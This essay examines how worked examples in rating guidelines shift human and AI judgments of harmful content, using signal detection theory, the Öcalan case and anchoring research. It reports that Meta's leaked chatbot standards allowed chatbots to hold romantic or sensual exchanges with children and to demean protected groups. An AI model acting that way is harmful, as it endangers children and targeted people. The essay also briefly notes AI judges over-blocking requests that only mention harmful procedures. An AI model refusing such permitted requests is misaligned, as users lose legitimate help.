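# How worked examples in rating guidelines shift judgments of harmful content

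## Rating guidelines, worked examples and the line between allowed and harmful

A rating guideline is a written set of instructions, definitions and examples that people follow when they label content as harmful or acceptable. Social media companies write guidelines for their moderators, and AI developers write them for the people who judge chatbot answers. Google's *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025), which contractors use to grade web pages, have separate sections on pages that harm individuals and pages that harm specified groups. Academic researchers write shorter guidelines when they build datasets of hate speech or threats. The people who apply a guideline are raters, also called moderators, annotators or reviewers.

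Many guidelines include worked examples, which are items shown with their correct label and often the reason for it. A writer who needs six examples may have thousands of equally valid ones to choose from, and the choice may affect where raters draw the line between allowed and harmful for other items. It may also affect AI judges, the models that label or score content, because developers train them on raters' labels or prompt them with the same examples.

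Guidelines vary widely in length. Facebook's moderators worked from about 300 pages in 2021, while *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), a dataset for testing chatbots in Albanian, has one line per category. It defines racist content as whatever "contains hate, stereotyping, or demeaning of a demographic group". More commonly, a guideline has a question for the rater and criteria for both harmful and allowed content. One in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) has raters mark content unsafe if sensitive expressions in it are "explicit, repeated, severe, or dominant", and safe if they are absent, mild or incidental.

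Some guidelines use a severity scale. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026) rates song lyrics as mild for a single profanity, moderate for "sustained" glorification and severe for "graphic" content. The answer options also matter. Raters in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) had no "borderline" option, so they had to put every doubtful video on one side or the other and record their uncertainty as low confidence.

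### One post, from guideline to model

On 25 January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), whom Turkey has imprisoned since 1999. The caption urged people to talk about ending his isolation in prison, through protests, hunger strikes, reading groups and memes. It did not mention the PKK, endorse violence or call for his release. Facebook (now Meta), which owned Instagram, had designated both Öcalan and the PKK as dangerous and banned "support or praise" for such people and groups.

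The Oversight Board, an independent body that hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, examined the removal of a post in its *Öcalan's isolation* decision. An automated system had flagged the post. A moderator read it as a call to action in support of Öcalan and removed it, and a second moderator also found a violation. Facebook had written guidance in 2017, partly with Öcalan in mind, that allowed discussion of the conditions in which a designated person is held. In 2018 it failed to carry that guidance over to a new review system, and the public rule did not define "support" until June 2021. Facebook found the lost guidance only after the Board took the case, and then restored the post. The Board thought the removal was wrong even without the guidance, so a careful reading of "support" might have been enough for the moderators to reach the right decision.

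Their verdict is a label, the category that a rater assigns to an item. Meta took the post down because of this label, and such labels also affect how later posts are judged. In its reply to the Board, *Case regarding the support of Abdullah Ӧcalan, founder of the PKK*, Meta explained that moderators answer a series of guiding questions about each post, and that the answers help to train the systems that predict whether new content breaks the rules. Such a system is a trained classifier, a model that developers fit to many labelled items so that it can label new ones.

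Classifiers usually output a probability. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, if 7 out of 10 raters find a comment toxic, a system might predict a 70% chance that someone will. If a guideline example changed the minds of three of those seven raters, the classifier's target would fall from 70% to 40%.

The Board asked Meta to remove from its training data, where necessary, the errors that moderators had made while the guidance was missing. Meta declined. The guidance had belonged to a set of supplementary details and examples, outside the guiding questions, and so in Meta's view did not contribute directly to the automated systems. This seems too quick. If an example changes how a moderator answers a guiding question, the change enters the training data through the answer, even though the text of the example does not. (How much of it survives training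 is a separate, empirical matter.)

Developers also use labels to train chatbots. Suppose a chatbot had drafted the Öcalan caption and a rater had marked the draft unacceptable. A developer can use many such ratings to train a reward model, which scores candidate answers as a stand-in for the raters' judgment, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Guidelines for these raters can be as long as those for moderators. A Reuters investigation, summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports*, describes a Meta document of more than 200 pages that defines acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who build and train the company's AI.

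The operator of a prompted AI judge puts the policy into the prompt together with the item, and the model returns a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a family of models built for this and contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which don't take the policy text as input and have to learn the line from labelled items alone. If the prompt contained only a ban on "support", an AI judge would have had to work out what counted as support, as the two moderators did. With the 2017 guidance in the prompt, the Öcalan post would have matched an explicit permission. Editing the prompt is convenient because changes take effect without retraining, but a badly chosen example takes effect just as fast. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than the prompted models.

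Policy prompts look much like guidelines for people. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a set of technical notes, describes a layout with definitions, a list of what violates the policy, a list of what is safe, and four to six short examples. In its instructions for a set of ready-made teen-safety policies, OpenAI tells developers that the model should base its decisions on the labels and examples in the prompt. People and models sometimes work from the same text. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), five human raters used a definition of harmful content and reference examples of harmful and harmless comments, and two AI judges used the same definition.

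### Why writers use examples

The moderators' decision depended on the word "support", and most guidelines have words like it. "Demeaning", "graphic" and "sustained" describe ways content can get worse, but they don't specify how bad it must be for the label to change. Two raters can agree that one joke is more demeaning than another and still disagree about whether either is demeaning enough to remove. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, which describes a widely used toxicity classifier, defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comment likely to make someone leave a discussion. Raters must decide for themselves how likely that has to be and whose reaction to consider.

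Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, argue that disagreement should be confined to borderline cases and that a definition should state where the borderline lies, for example whether it covers anything that might spoil a pleasant forum or only messages that might break the law. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review, notes that a broad definition risks flagging benign language, while a narrow one can miss toxicity that is only implied.

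More definitions may not close the gap, because no set of rules anticipates every post. When OpenAI introduced its teen-safety policies, it observed that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. An example shows which side of the line an actual item falls on, which another adjective cannot do. Meta says its examples for moderators help reduce the role of subjectivity. In 2025 the Oversight Board asked Meta to add more examples to its rules on hateful ideologies, including some that do not name the ideology, and Meta committed to implementing the request in full.

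There is good evidence that fuller guidelines make raters more consistent. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.20 among raters who gave their personal opinion, 0.15 among those given a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 among those given detailed guidelines.

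This was real hate-speech labelling, and the difference is very large. But the whole guideline changed between groups, so the effect of the examples can't be separated from that of the other changes. Agreement also doesn't show where raters drew the line between allowed and harmful, since twenty raters can agree just as well on a strict standard as on a lenient one.

### Kinds of worked example

A clear example is an item that nearly everyone would label the same way. It shows what the category is about but leaves much content undecided. A boundary example lies close to the line and is most informative when paired with one on the other side. The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) describes training material in which Meta marked hypothetical posts "Allow" or "Remove", some of them very similar. The material allowed a post that called migrants no better than vomit, but not one whose writer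 claimed that Muslims made them want to throw up.

According to the material, the post was removed because it accuses a group of causing sickness. Raters can apply a stated reason to posts that look quite different from the example. Without the reason, a rater might conclude from this pair that Meta protects Muslims but not migrants, or that it treats verbs more severely than comparisons.

A counterexample is an item that seems to fit a rule but doesn't, or seems not to fit it but does. Khurana and colleagues give the example "They should lock you up!", which is threatening but isn't hate speech under their approach because nothing ties it to the target's group. Adding a slur against that group makes it hate speech. Counterexamples guard against judging by keyword, a mistake AI judges also make. Under one criterion in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in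 Content Moderation*, content is unsafe only if it gives usable instructions for something harmful, but models also blocked requests that only mentioned a harmful procedure.

These kinds overlap, and many examples start as disputes. In *ALTO* (2026), a dataset on online gender-based violence, the researchers met their annotators after each of the first two batches to discuss disagreements. Their definition had left unclear how to label posts that target men with slurs normally aimed at women. They decided that such posts are gendered but usually not gender-based violence, changed the guideline, and had the earlier items relabelled.

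Examples can also be wrong. The Meta material included a post that used a slur about a 17-year-old transgender girl and marked it as allowed. After publication, a spokesperson told The Intercept that the company had meant the post as an example of content moderators should remove. A moderator who followed the example before it was corrected would have made the wrong decision.

### Threshold, sensitivity and flag rate

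A flag rate, the share of items that raters label harmful, can change for two different reasons, so comparing flag rates alone does not show how examples affect judgments. Signal detection theory separates the two reasons. Psychologists developed it in the 1940s and 1950s and applied it to tasks such as reading radar signals. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper from Facebook, applies it to people who label posts for bullying.

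In this model, each post gives the rater some amount of evidence that it breaks the rule, which can be thought of as perceived severity. The severities of benign posts form a bell curve, and those of harmful posts form a second, overlapping bell curve further up the scale. The rater flags a post as harmful when its perceived severity exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is how well the rater tells more harmful from less harmful content, wherever the threshold lies. In the model, it is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their common spread, written d′ ("d-prime").

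In this example, the benign curve is centered at 0 and the harmful curve at 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1, and 10% of items are harmful. For a threshold t, the share of benign items flagged is 1 − Φ(t) and the share of harmful items caught is 1 − Φ(t − 1.5), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. The threshold then rises from 0.75 to 1.25.

| | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 1.25 |
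|---|---|---|
| Harmful items caught | 77% | 60% |
| Benign items flagged (false alarms) | 23% | 11% |
| Flag rate | 28% | 15.5% |
| Flagged items that are in fact harmful | 27% | 39% |
| All items labelled correctly | 77% | 86% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The flag rate falls by almost half, and raters miss 40 of every 100 harmful items, up from 23. Overall accuracy rises by nine points, even though the raters are no better than before at telling harmful items from benign ones. It rises only because nine in ten items are benign, so a rater who flags less is right more often.

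*Fairness On The Ground* also gives a formula for the trade-off that a threshold implies. At a threshold of 0.75, an item exactly at the threshold has a 10% chance of being harmful, so flagging it makes sense only if a missed harm is at least nine times as bad as a false alarm. At 1.25, the chance is 19% and the ratio falls to a little over four. If a new set of examples moved raters from the first threshold to the second, the guideline's writers would have roughly halved the weight they give to missed harm without changing the rule's wording.

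A gain in sensitivity, by contrast, can reduce both kinds of error. If the harmful curve moves from 1.5 to 2 and the threshold stays midway between the curves, now at 1, raters catch 84% of harmful items and flag 16% of benign ones. The overall flag rate also drops, to 23%, so someone who watched only that number could mistake more accurate raters for more lenient ones.

To separate sensitivity from the threshold, a researcher needs correct labels to compare with the raters' labels. Sensitivity is z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z is the inverse of Φ, and it equals 1.5 for both columns of the table. For items with graded scores, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) plots how often a language model answers yes against the score. The steepness of the curve measures sensitivity, and the threshold is the score at which the answers change from mostly no to mostly yes. The paper is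 about when a model should act, but the method also applies to labels of harm.

Two difficulties are specific to harmful content. First, the model assumes two groups of posts, and *Fairness On The Ground* acknowledges that it gives wrong estimates if there is a third group of truly ambiguous posts, which are the ones boundary examples address. Second, the correct labels come from experts who apply the written policy, so a new example may change the experts' answers too. In that case, a shift in the raters' judgments would reflect a change in the rule rather than bias.

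Flag rates also change for reasons unrelated to examples. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 people label 3,000 tweets under five screen layouts, with the same definitions and examples throughout. The share labelled hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across layouts, and models trained on the five sets of labels made different predictions. The researchers did not treat any set of labels as the truth, so we cannot tell from their figures how much of the spread came from the threshold and how much from sensitivity.

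The remaining question is whether changing only the examples, while the rule stays fixed, shifts raters' threshold, their sensitivity, or both, and in which direction and by how much. A guideline that shows only extreme cases might teach raters to let milder ones pass, or it might make the milder ones look worse by association. Pairs of boundary examples might leave the average threshold unchanged but improve discrimination close to it. Röttger and colleagues varied the whole guideline and Kern and colleagues varied the screen layout, so neither experiment isolates the effect of examples. Few studies have tested this directly on safety guidelines, and much of the relevant evidence comes from people judging other things, such as student essays or employees' performance.

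## When an example states the rule and when it biases the rating

Suppose a forum asks its raters to remove posts that demean people because of their age. The guideline's writer is choosing between two examples of a harmful post. One calls pensioners parasites who should be left to die, and the other claims that nobody over 70 is fit to vote. She would remove both, so both are valid examples. Raters then judge a joke about a 75-year-old colleague who needs his grandson to open an email. If the guideline shows the post about parasites, 30 out of 100 raters flag the joke, compared with 55 if it shows the post about voting. Under a majority vote, the joke stays up with the first example and comes down with the second.

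The numbers are invented, but the comparison is a real kind of test, an example-swap experiment: raters get the same rule with different, equally valid examples, and a researcher compares their labels. ("Choosing examples and measuring their effect" deals with how to run one and how many raters it needs.)

The 25-point gap may not be bias, because the writer may have wanted jokes like this removed and picked the voting post to make that clear. If so, the voting post worked as intended, and the problem is the other guideline, which left most raters too lenient.

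### Illustrating, settling and pulling

Some examples only illustrate what the rule already decides. Under one definition that Röttger and colleagues gave their raters, a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets either a protected group or people for belonging to one. A post that abuses women for being women meets both conditions, so showing it to raters adds nothing to the rule. Labels may still change because some raters will have misread the definition, but those changes correct mistakes.

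Other examples settle a case that the rule left open. The definition behind the dataset on online gender-based violence, for instance, did not at first make clear how to label posts that attack men with slurs normally aimed at women. If the researchers added such a post to the guideline with the label they later chose, they would want it to change how raters label similar posts.

An example can also bias ratings unintentionally. The writer included the post about leaving pensioners to die only to show what "because of their age" means, but raters who have just read it may find the email joke trivial by comparison. Or they may focus on its topic, noticing posts about healthcare but missing posts about jobs.

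A single example can illustrate a rule, settle an unclear case and bias ratings, each for different posts. The voting post illustrates the ban for posts that make the same claim in other words. It also settles whether a claim about older people's competence counts as demeaning when it contains no insult. And it may make raters stricter about jokes, which the guideline's writer never considered. So the writer has to consider an example's effect on each kind of post, rather than classify the whole example as sound or biasing.

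### The argument for calling a shift bias

Someone who calls the 25-point gap bias is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. Both groups of raters had the same rule text.
2. Both sets of examples fit that text.
3. Nobody decided that the two sets should differ in effect.
4. The two groups' labels differ.

If all four hold, something that nobody chose has changed the labels. "Bias" here means a fault in how the labels were produced, even if the raters reasoned well. A rater who sees only extreme examples can sensibly infer that the writer cares about extreme posts, since the writer could have shown a milder one. But if the writer simply used the first post she found, the labels are still biased.

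Swapping the examples in a guideline can also change its rules, because examples often come with reasons, and a reason can itself be a rule. Suppose one group's guideline explains that the voting post is harmful "because it treats older people as incompetent". Those raters now have a general principle that covers the email joke, and the other group does not. To isolate the effect of the examples, an experimenter would have to leave the reasons out or find a pair of examples that share one.

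The second premise is weaker than it looks, because "fit" can mean two things. An example may merely be compatible with the text, which is easy when the text is vague. A writer could mark the voting post harmful or allowed without contradicting the word "demean". Or the policy's author may endorse the label, and the argument has force only in this second sense. If one set contains a label the author would reject, that error misled the raters who followed it, and no subtler explanation is needed. Even if the author endorses every label, the set as a whole can mislead. Six correctly labeled examples that are all extreme, for instance, suggest a high threshold.

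Finding out whether anybody decided on the difference requires asking the people involved and checking the records. Writers often choose examples by feel, which may reflect an unwritten view about where the line belongs. In a large organisation, one team may write the rule, a second may add examples and a third may approve the result, so that no one person knows what the whole was meant to do. Even if nobody decided on the difference at first, once the forum's writer has seen that 55 raters flag the joke with one example and 30 with the other, keeping either example is a decision.

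The remaining evidence is the labels. The experimenter has to assign raters to the groups at random, and the gap between the groups' labels has to be larger than chance would produce. The experimenter has to compare individual labels as well as overall flag rates, because one set of examples might make raters stricter about jokes and more lenient about insults. That would change many labels but hardly move the overall rate.

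Even a large and reliable gap doesn't show which set of examples is faulty. If the policy's author says the email joke is allowed, 30 raters in the first group are wrong and 55 in the second. If she says it is harmful, 70 are wrong in the first and 45 in the second. The gap is 25 points either way, so an example-swap experiment shows that the choice of examples matters, but we need the author's answer to know which set misled more raters.

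### Does a vague rule have a line of its own?

The most serious objection to this argument is that it assumes the author has an answer. If the word "demean" doesn't determine whether the email joke is over the line, then perhaps no line exists until somebody supplies examples. The two guidelines would then be different rules that share a sentence. Each group of raters would have applied the rule it was given, with no separate standard to depart from.

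Evidence from real hate-speech labelling gives the objection some support. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, raters given only a short, two-part definition agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their personal opinion, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The researchers infer that raters with so little instruction tend to fall back on their own views. The test was hard, since every post had already split an earlier panel of three annotators two to one, but these are the posts for which a guideline needs to draw a line.

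However, the writer of a rule may have a line in mind that raters cannot find in the text. The group with detailed guidelines agreed closely on the same 200 posts, so the researchers evidently had much more to say about hate speech than the short definition contained. The forum's writer may also have meant more than she wrote. She can look at the email joke and say whether she meant to ban it. If she answers readily, without knowing which examples the raters saw, she already had a line in mind, and it makes sense to say that one group's labels depart from it.

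This reply depends on when and how the guideline's author is asked. She may form a view of the joke only when someone asks her about it. Her answer is then useful for the next version of the guideline, but it can't show that last month's raters departed from her intention. If the author is a committee, its members may give different answers. Her answers may also shift towards the examples she has been working with, as the raters' labels do. And an author who is asked after a public scandal has an obvious motive to say that she never meant it. Her answers are most useful when she writes them down before the ratings start, for posts that are not in the guideline.

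So the objection holds for some posts but not others. If the guideline's author had a definite answer for a post and the examples moved raters away from it, the examples biased the ratings. If she had no answer, the labels can't be biased against her intention, but they are arbitrary, because a different and equally acceptable example would have reversed them. The distinction may not matter much to someone whose joke is removed, but it does affect the remedy. Better examples can correct the bias, but when the labels are arbitrary, the author first has to decide how such posts should be rated.

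### Applying a policy and reporting a view

The author's answer is the right standard only if raters are supposed to apply the author's policy. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two ways of setting up a labelling task. In prescriptive labelling, raters set aside their own opinions and apply the one belief spelled out in the guideline. In descriptive labelling, raters report their own opinions, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. Neither is better in general. A company that wants a classifier to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know which posts people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

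A sentence in the instructions can determine whether an example states the rule or biases the rating. In the experiment, researchers asked the descriptive group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and told them to disregard what other people might think. They gave the prescriptive group a link to the criteria for hate speech, asked, "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and told them to disregard their own feelings.

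The same worked example can improve the data when raters are applying a policy and bias it when they are giving their own opinions. The forum's raters learn from the post about voting, marked harmful, how the policy treats such posts. A rater who sees nothing wrong with the post should still label it harmful, and the example has worked if she does. But suppose a researcher wants to know what people over 70 think of such posts, and puts the same example at the top of the questionnaire. Respondents then learn what the researcher thinks before they give their own view. If 55% of them call the email joke hateful, the figure mixes their opinion with the researcher's, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. The example has biased the data even though many respondents would have chosen the same label for it themselves.

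When an example shifts prescriptive labels towards the answer the policy's author would give, it improves them, because that answer is the right one. Descriptive labels should record what the rater would have said without the example, so any shift makes them less accurate. In a survey, asking the author where she meant to draw the line doesn't help, because she isn't supposed to draw one.

A survey can still include an example that shows how to use the answer form, which should do little harm if its content is unrelated to the topic. Respondents may also need to know whether "hateful" includes plain rudeness, though each such clarification makes the task more prescriptive. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends the prescriptive approach for building a content moderation system, and suggests a looser definition with fewer criteria when the aim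 is to capture people's own beliefs.

Disagreement between raters also means different things under a policy and in a survey. Under a policy, it signals that someone misapplied the guideline or that the guideline is inadequate, and in the second case Röttger and colleagues want its writers to clarify or extend it. In a survey, disagreement may be the finding. An example that led every respondent to the same answer would then score well on the usual measures of agreement, but it would hide the differences the researcher set out to measure.

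When the same researchers reviewed 11 English-language datasets on hate speech and abuse, they could not determine whether two of them were meant to record the creators' view or the annotators'. One gave annotators a brief definition but made the label depend partly on the intent they perceived. The other listed 11 detailed criteria, but one was the use of a "problematic" hashtag, and annotators had to decide what was problematic. If an example had changed the labels in either dataset, we could not tell whether it had guided the annotators or biased their answers, because the creators had not settled whose view the labels should record.

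### Meta's chatbot standards

The task in Meta's document on chatbot behaviour was clearly prescriptive, but people still disputed which text was the rule. Reuters reported on the document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", on 14 August 2025. It runs to more than 200 pages and covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The document listed approval from Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

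Much of the document consisted of worked examples: sample prompts with acceptable and unacceptable responses, and notes giving the reason. Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz explained in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025) that "acceptable" meant nobody would bother to adjust the model because of the answer, not that the answer was good. The examples therefore marked a threshold, and some came in pairs on either side of it. For a request to show children fighting, an image of a punch was acceptable, but a realistic image of a far more serious injury was not.

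The examples that caused the scandal concerned children. The document allowed romantic or sensual conversation with a child, and one sample response to an eight-year-old admired the child's body in romantic language. The note beside it generally permitted comments on a child's attractiveness, though chatbots were not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed these passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples and notes "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibited content that sexualizes children and sexualized role play between adults and minors. Meta had not yet revised other passages that Reuters had raised, including one that let Meta AI write statements demeaning people for a protected characteristic, as an exception to a ban on hate speech.

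Meta said that the policies were the operative rule for the people doing the work, and that the examples were not part of them. In The Verge's *Meta’s AI policies let chatbots get romantic with minors*, Stone describes hundreds of examples, notes and annotations, "separate from the policies", that came from teams working through hypothetical scenarios. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* recalls that a company representative also told the site the passages were hypotheticals and not actual policy. Meta has a point, because a policy can survive a bad example, just as a wrong answer in the back of a textbook doesn't change arithmetic.

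But contractors work from the text they are given. Horwitz told Hendrix that contract workers who trained the models consulted this document, and he called it "an operational document" that the company was using for training. The note beside the disputed example also stated a general permission, which is a rule wherever it appears.

A contractor who knew both texts might not even have noticed a conflict. A ban on content that "sexualizes" children leaves open where sexualizing begins. The document permitted romantic compliments and prohibited descriptions of sexual desirability, so a reader could have taken the example as an explanation of the ban. This illustrates the objection about vague rules, because the example supplied a line that the general wording lacked. The document was therefore probably the rule that staff and contractors followed, whatever senior people had intended. This is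 less likely if contractors also had the separate policies and knew that these took priority.

The case does not fit the four-premise argument for bias, though it appears to. If Meta's account is right, the examples contradicted the policy, so the second premise fails and the problem was an error. If the people who approved the document read and accepted these passages, the third premise fails, because somebody did decide. (A signature on 200 pages is weak evidence that the signer read every example.) In both versions, the examples settled a case, whether by mistake or on purpose.

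The published accounts don't compare ratings made with and without the examples, so how far the examples moved anyone's ratings is unknown. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* cites internal tests in which Meta's chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, but chatbots can break a policy for many reasons, so the figure can't be attributed to the examples.

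### Asking Meta which line it meant

Stone did not tell The Verge who added the notes or how long they had been there. The day after the Reuters report, US Senator Josh Hawley (2025) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, demanding every draft and version of the standards, the guidelines for evaluators, and records showing who decided to remove or revise passages, when and why. Senator Brian Schatz (2025) asked which individuals or teams had to approve the chatbot policies for users under 18. Meta missed the first deadline for Hawley's documents, citing a technical issue, and later began to provide them, according to Fox News' *Leaked Meta documents show how AI chatbots handle child exploitation*.

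The same article describes a second leak, of the revised guidelines that contractors were using. These required chatbots to refuse any sexual roleplay involving minors and to avoid roleplay that portrays a character under 18, but allowed educational discussion of exploitation and how grooming works. Contractors have much less to interpret in a ban on portraying anyone under 18 than in a ban on sexualizing minors, so they need examples less.

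Both versions became public only through leaks. Röttger and colleagues say one advantage of prescriptive guidelines is that people can review and challenge the belief they encode, but outsiders can do so only if they can read the guidelines. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found the secrecy understandable but frustrating, because documents like Meta's are some of the best evidence of how such systems can be expected to behave.

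In January 2026, internal messages filed in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general provided further evidence about Meta's intentions. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report, describes safety staff objecting in early 2024 to chatbots built for romance. One employee relayed Zuckerberg's view that companions should not have "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that adults should not use under-18 characters for romance. According to a meeting summary, he wanted a policy "less restrictive than proposed". By March 2024, two employees were writing about romance chatbots that users under 18 would be allowed to use.

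Meta accused the state of cherry-picking and said the documents showed Zuckerberg giving instructions to keep explicit chatbots from younger users. The reported messages do not identify who wrote or approved the examples in the standards, but they show people at the company separating romantic from explicit conversation and arguing over which to allow minors. The examples made a similar distinction. This makes it less plausible that the passages were a slip on a subject nobody had considered, but it is far from proof that anyone chose them. The week before the filing became public, Meta had removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until a new version was ready.

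## Anchoring and comparison effects in judgments of severity

Psychologists have measured for decades how far a reference point moves people's judgments, mostly using material such as quantities, colours and research proposals. None of the experiments below used a guideline for harmful content, so their findings apply to rating harmful content only to the extent that the tasks are similar.

In some findings, judgments move towards an example, which is called assimilation, and in others they move away from it, which is called contrast. Assimilation to an extreme example of harm makes raters stricter about milder posts, while contrast makes them more lenient.

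### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move toward a value they have just considered. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated it with a wheel of fortune that gave a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

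Anchoring has replicated very well. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, put four anchoring questions to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four produced the effect, and it was larger than in the original experiments. But these questions invited people to relate the anchor value to the answer. The evidence is weaker for numbers that people just happen to see. Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020) found little sign that such numbers shift estimates of prices. A worked example falls between these two cases, because guidelines don't usually tell raters to compare every post with the example, but many raters presumably do.

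The anchor can also be a person's own first guess. In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) had crowd workers judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic. Workers who saw everything at once matched the official labels 81% of the time. Others first had to judge from the document's age, its length and a meaningless random number, and could change their answer after seeing the title and text. Their final accuracy was 67%, and they called 43% of documents relevant, compared with 54% in the first group. Accuracy did not fall when workers saw the title and text first and the useless details afterwards, so the two-step procedure itself did not cause the drop.

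### Why anchors pull

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor value, move towards a plausible answer and stop too soon. In one demonstration, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. Multiplying the first few numbers gives a higher starting point in the descending version, and both medians were far below the correct answer, 40,320.

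To have this effect, a worked example has to supply a starting value. Suppose the forum's guideline gives the post about leaving pensioners to die a severity of 9 out of 10. A rater scoring the joke about the colleague and his email might start at 9, adjust downwards and stop at 6, although she would have given it 4 without the example. An example marked only "harmful" supplies no number, but a rater might still start from the label and look for reasons to depart from it.

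Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed that anchoring works through selective accessibility rather than adjustment from the anchor. On this account, someone who compares a target with an anchor value first considers whether the two might be equal, which brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. These facts are still in mind when the person makes an estimate. In one test, people compared the height or width of Berlin's Brandenburg Gate with a number of metres, then estimated its height or width. The number had much less effect when the two dimensions differed. If people were simply adjusting from a number, the change of dimension should not have mattered.

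Selective accessibility implies that an example's content matters as well as its severity. A rater who compares the email joke with the post about pensioners may look for similarities, notice that both treat older people as a burden, and judge the joke more harshly. If she looks for differences, she will notice that the joke wishes nobody any harm and judge it more mildly. The account therefore allows both assimilation and contrast, which makes it hard to refute unless a researcher can predict what raters will look for. It has also lost some support because Harris and colleagues (2019) failed to replicate one of its key results.

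Frederick and Mochon (2012) argue in *A Scale Distortion Theory of Anchoring* that an anchor changes how people use the response scale but not their impression of the object. In one of their experiments, people gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight after estimating the weight of a much lighter animal. After small numbers, 1,000 pounds sounds like a lot, so a smaller number seems enough to express the same impression of a giraffe. Related judgments on other scales did not shift.

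Scale distortion predicts that an example with a severity score will pull other scores on that scale towards it without changing the order in which raters rank the posts. An example without a score should have little effect, unless raters treat the label as a kind of scale. Raters who have seen "harmful" applied only to a call to let people die may reserve the word for posts that are as bad, which would be a contrast effect.

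A researcher can recover raters' views by rescaling their scores if the worked example changed only how they use the scale, but not if it made them notice different things in the posts.

### Severity relative to the rest of the set

Writers on labelling sometimes call contrast "anchoring". *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) includes anchoring among 12 biases that designers of crowd tasks should check for. In its example, workers judge whether products are relevant to the search "paella pan". After seeing several products that clearly aren't pans, they may be more likely to accept an ordinary saucepan. This is contrast, because the judgment of the saucepan has moved away from the earlier products. A guideline writer who confused the two would expect extreme examples to make raters stricter when they were making them more lenient.

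The psychologist Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, published in 1965, expresses contrast as a formula. The judgment J of an item is

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's position in the range: its distance above the lowest item, divided by the distance between the lowest and the highest. F is its position in the ranking, the share of the other items that lie below it. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the importance of the range relative to the ranking. With w = 0.5, an item of severity 5 gets these values in three different sets:

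| Severities in the set | R | F | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 10 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The item looks much worse among items of severity 1, 2, 3 and 6 than among items of severity 1, 3, 7 and 9, because the other items are milder. Adding an item of severity 10 cancels most of the difference, mainly by stretching the range. A rater who flags everything she judges above 0.6 would flag the item in the middle row but not in the other two.

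A worked example could act as that extreme item if raters treat it as one more member of the set. They may not, since a rater may see six examples and then thousands of posts. Some evidence suggests that early items have a lasting influence. In *Early impressions count* (Zhang, Kemp and Grace, 2026), 53 people in two experiments sorted 30 numbers or arcs, one at a time, into five ordered categories. The categories they formed over the first five or ten items often persisted to the thirtieth. The number of items in a category after five trials correlated with the number after 30 at between 0.38 and 0.76, though the later count includes the first five items, which inflates these figures. If raters form their sense of severity as quickly, six examples could be enough to shape it.

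### When clear cases become rare

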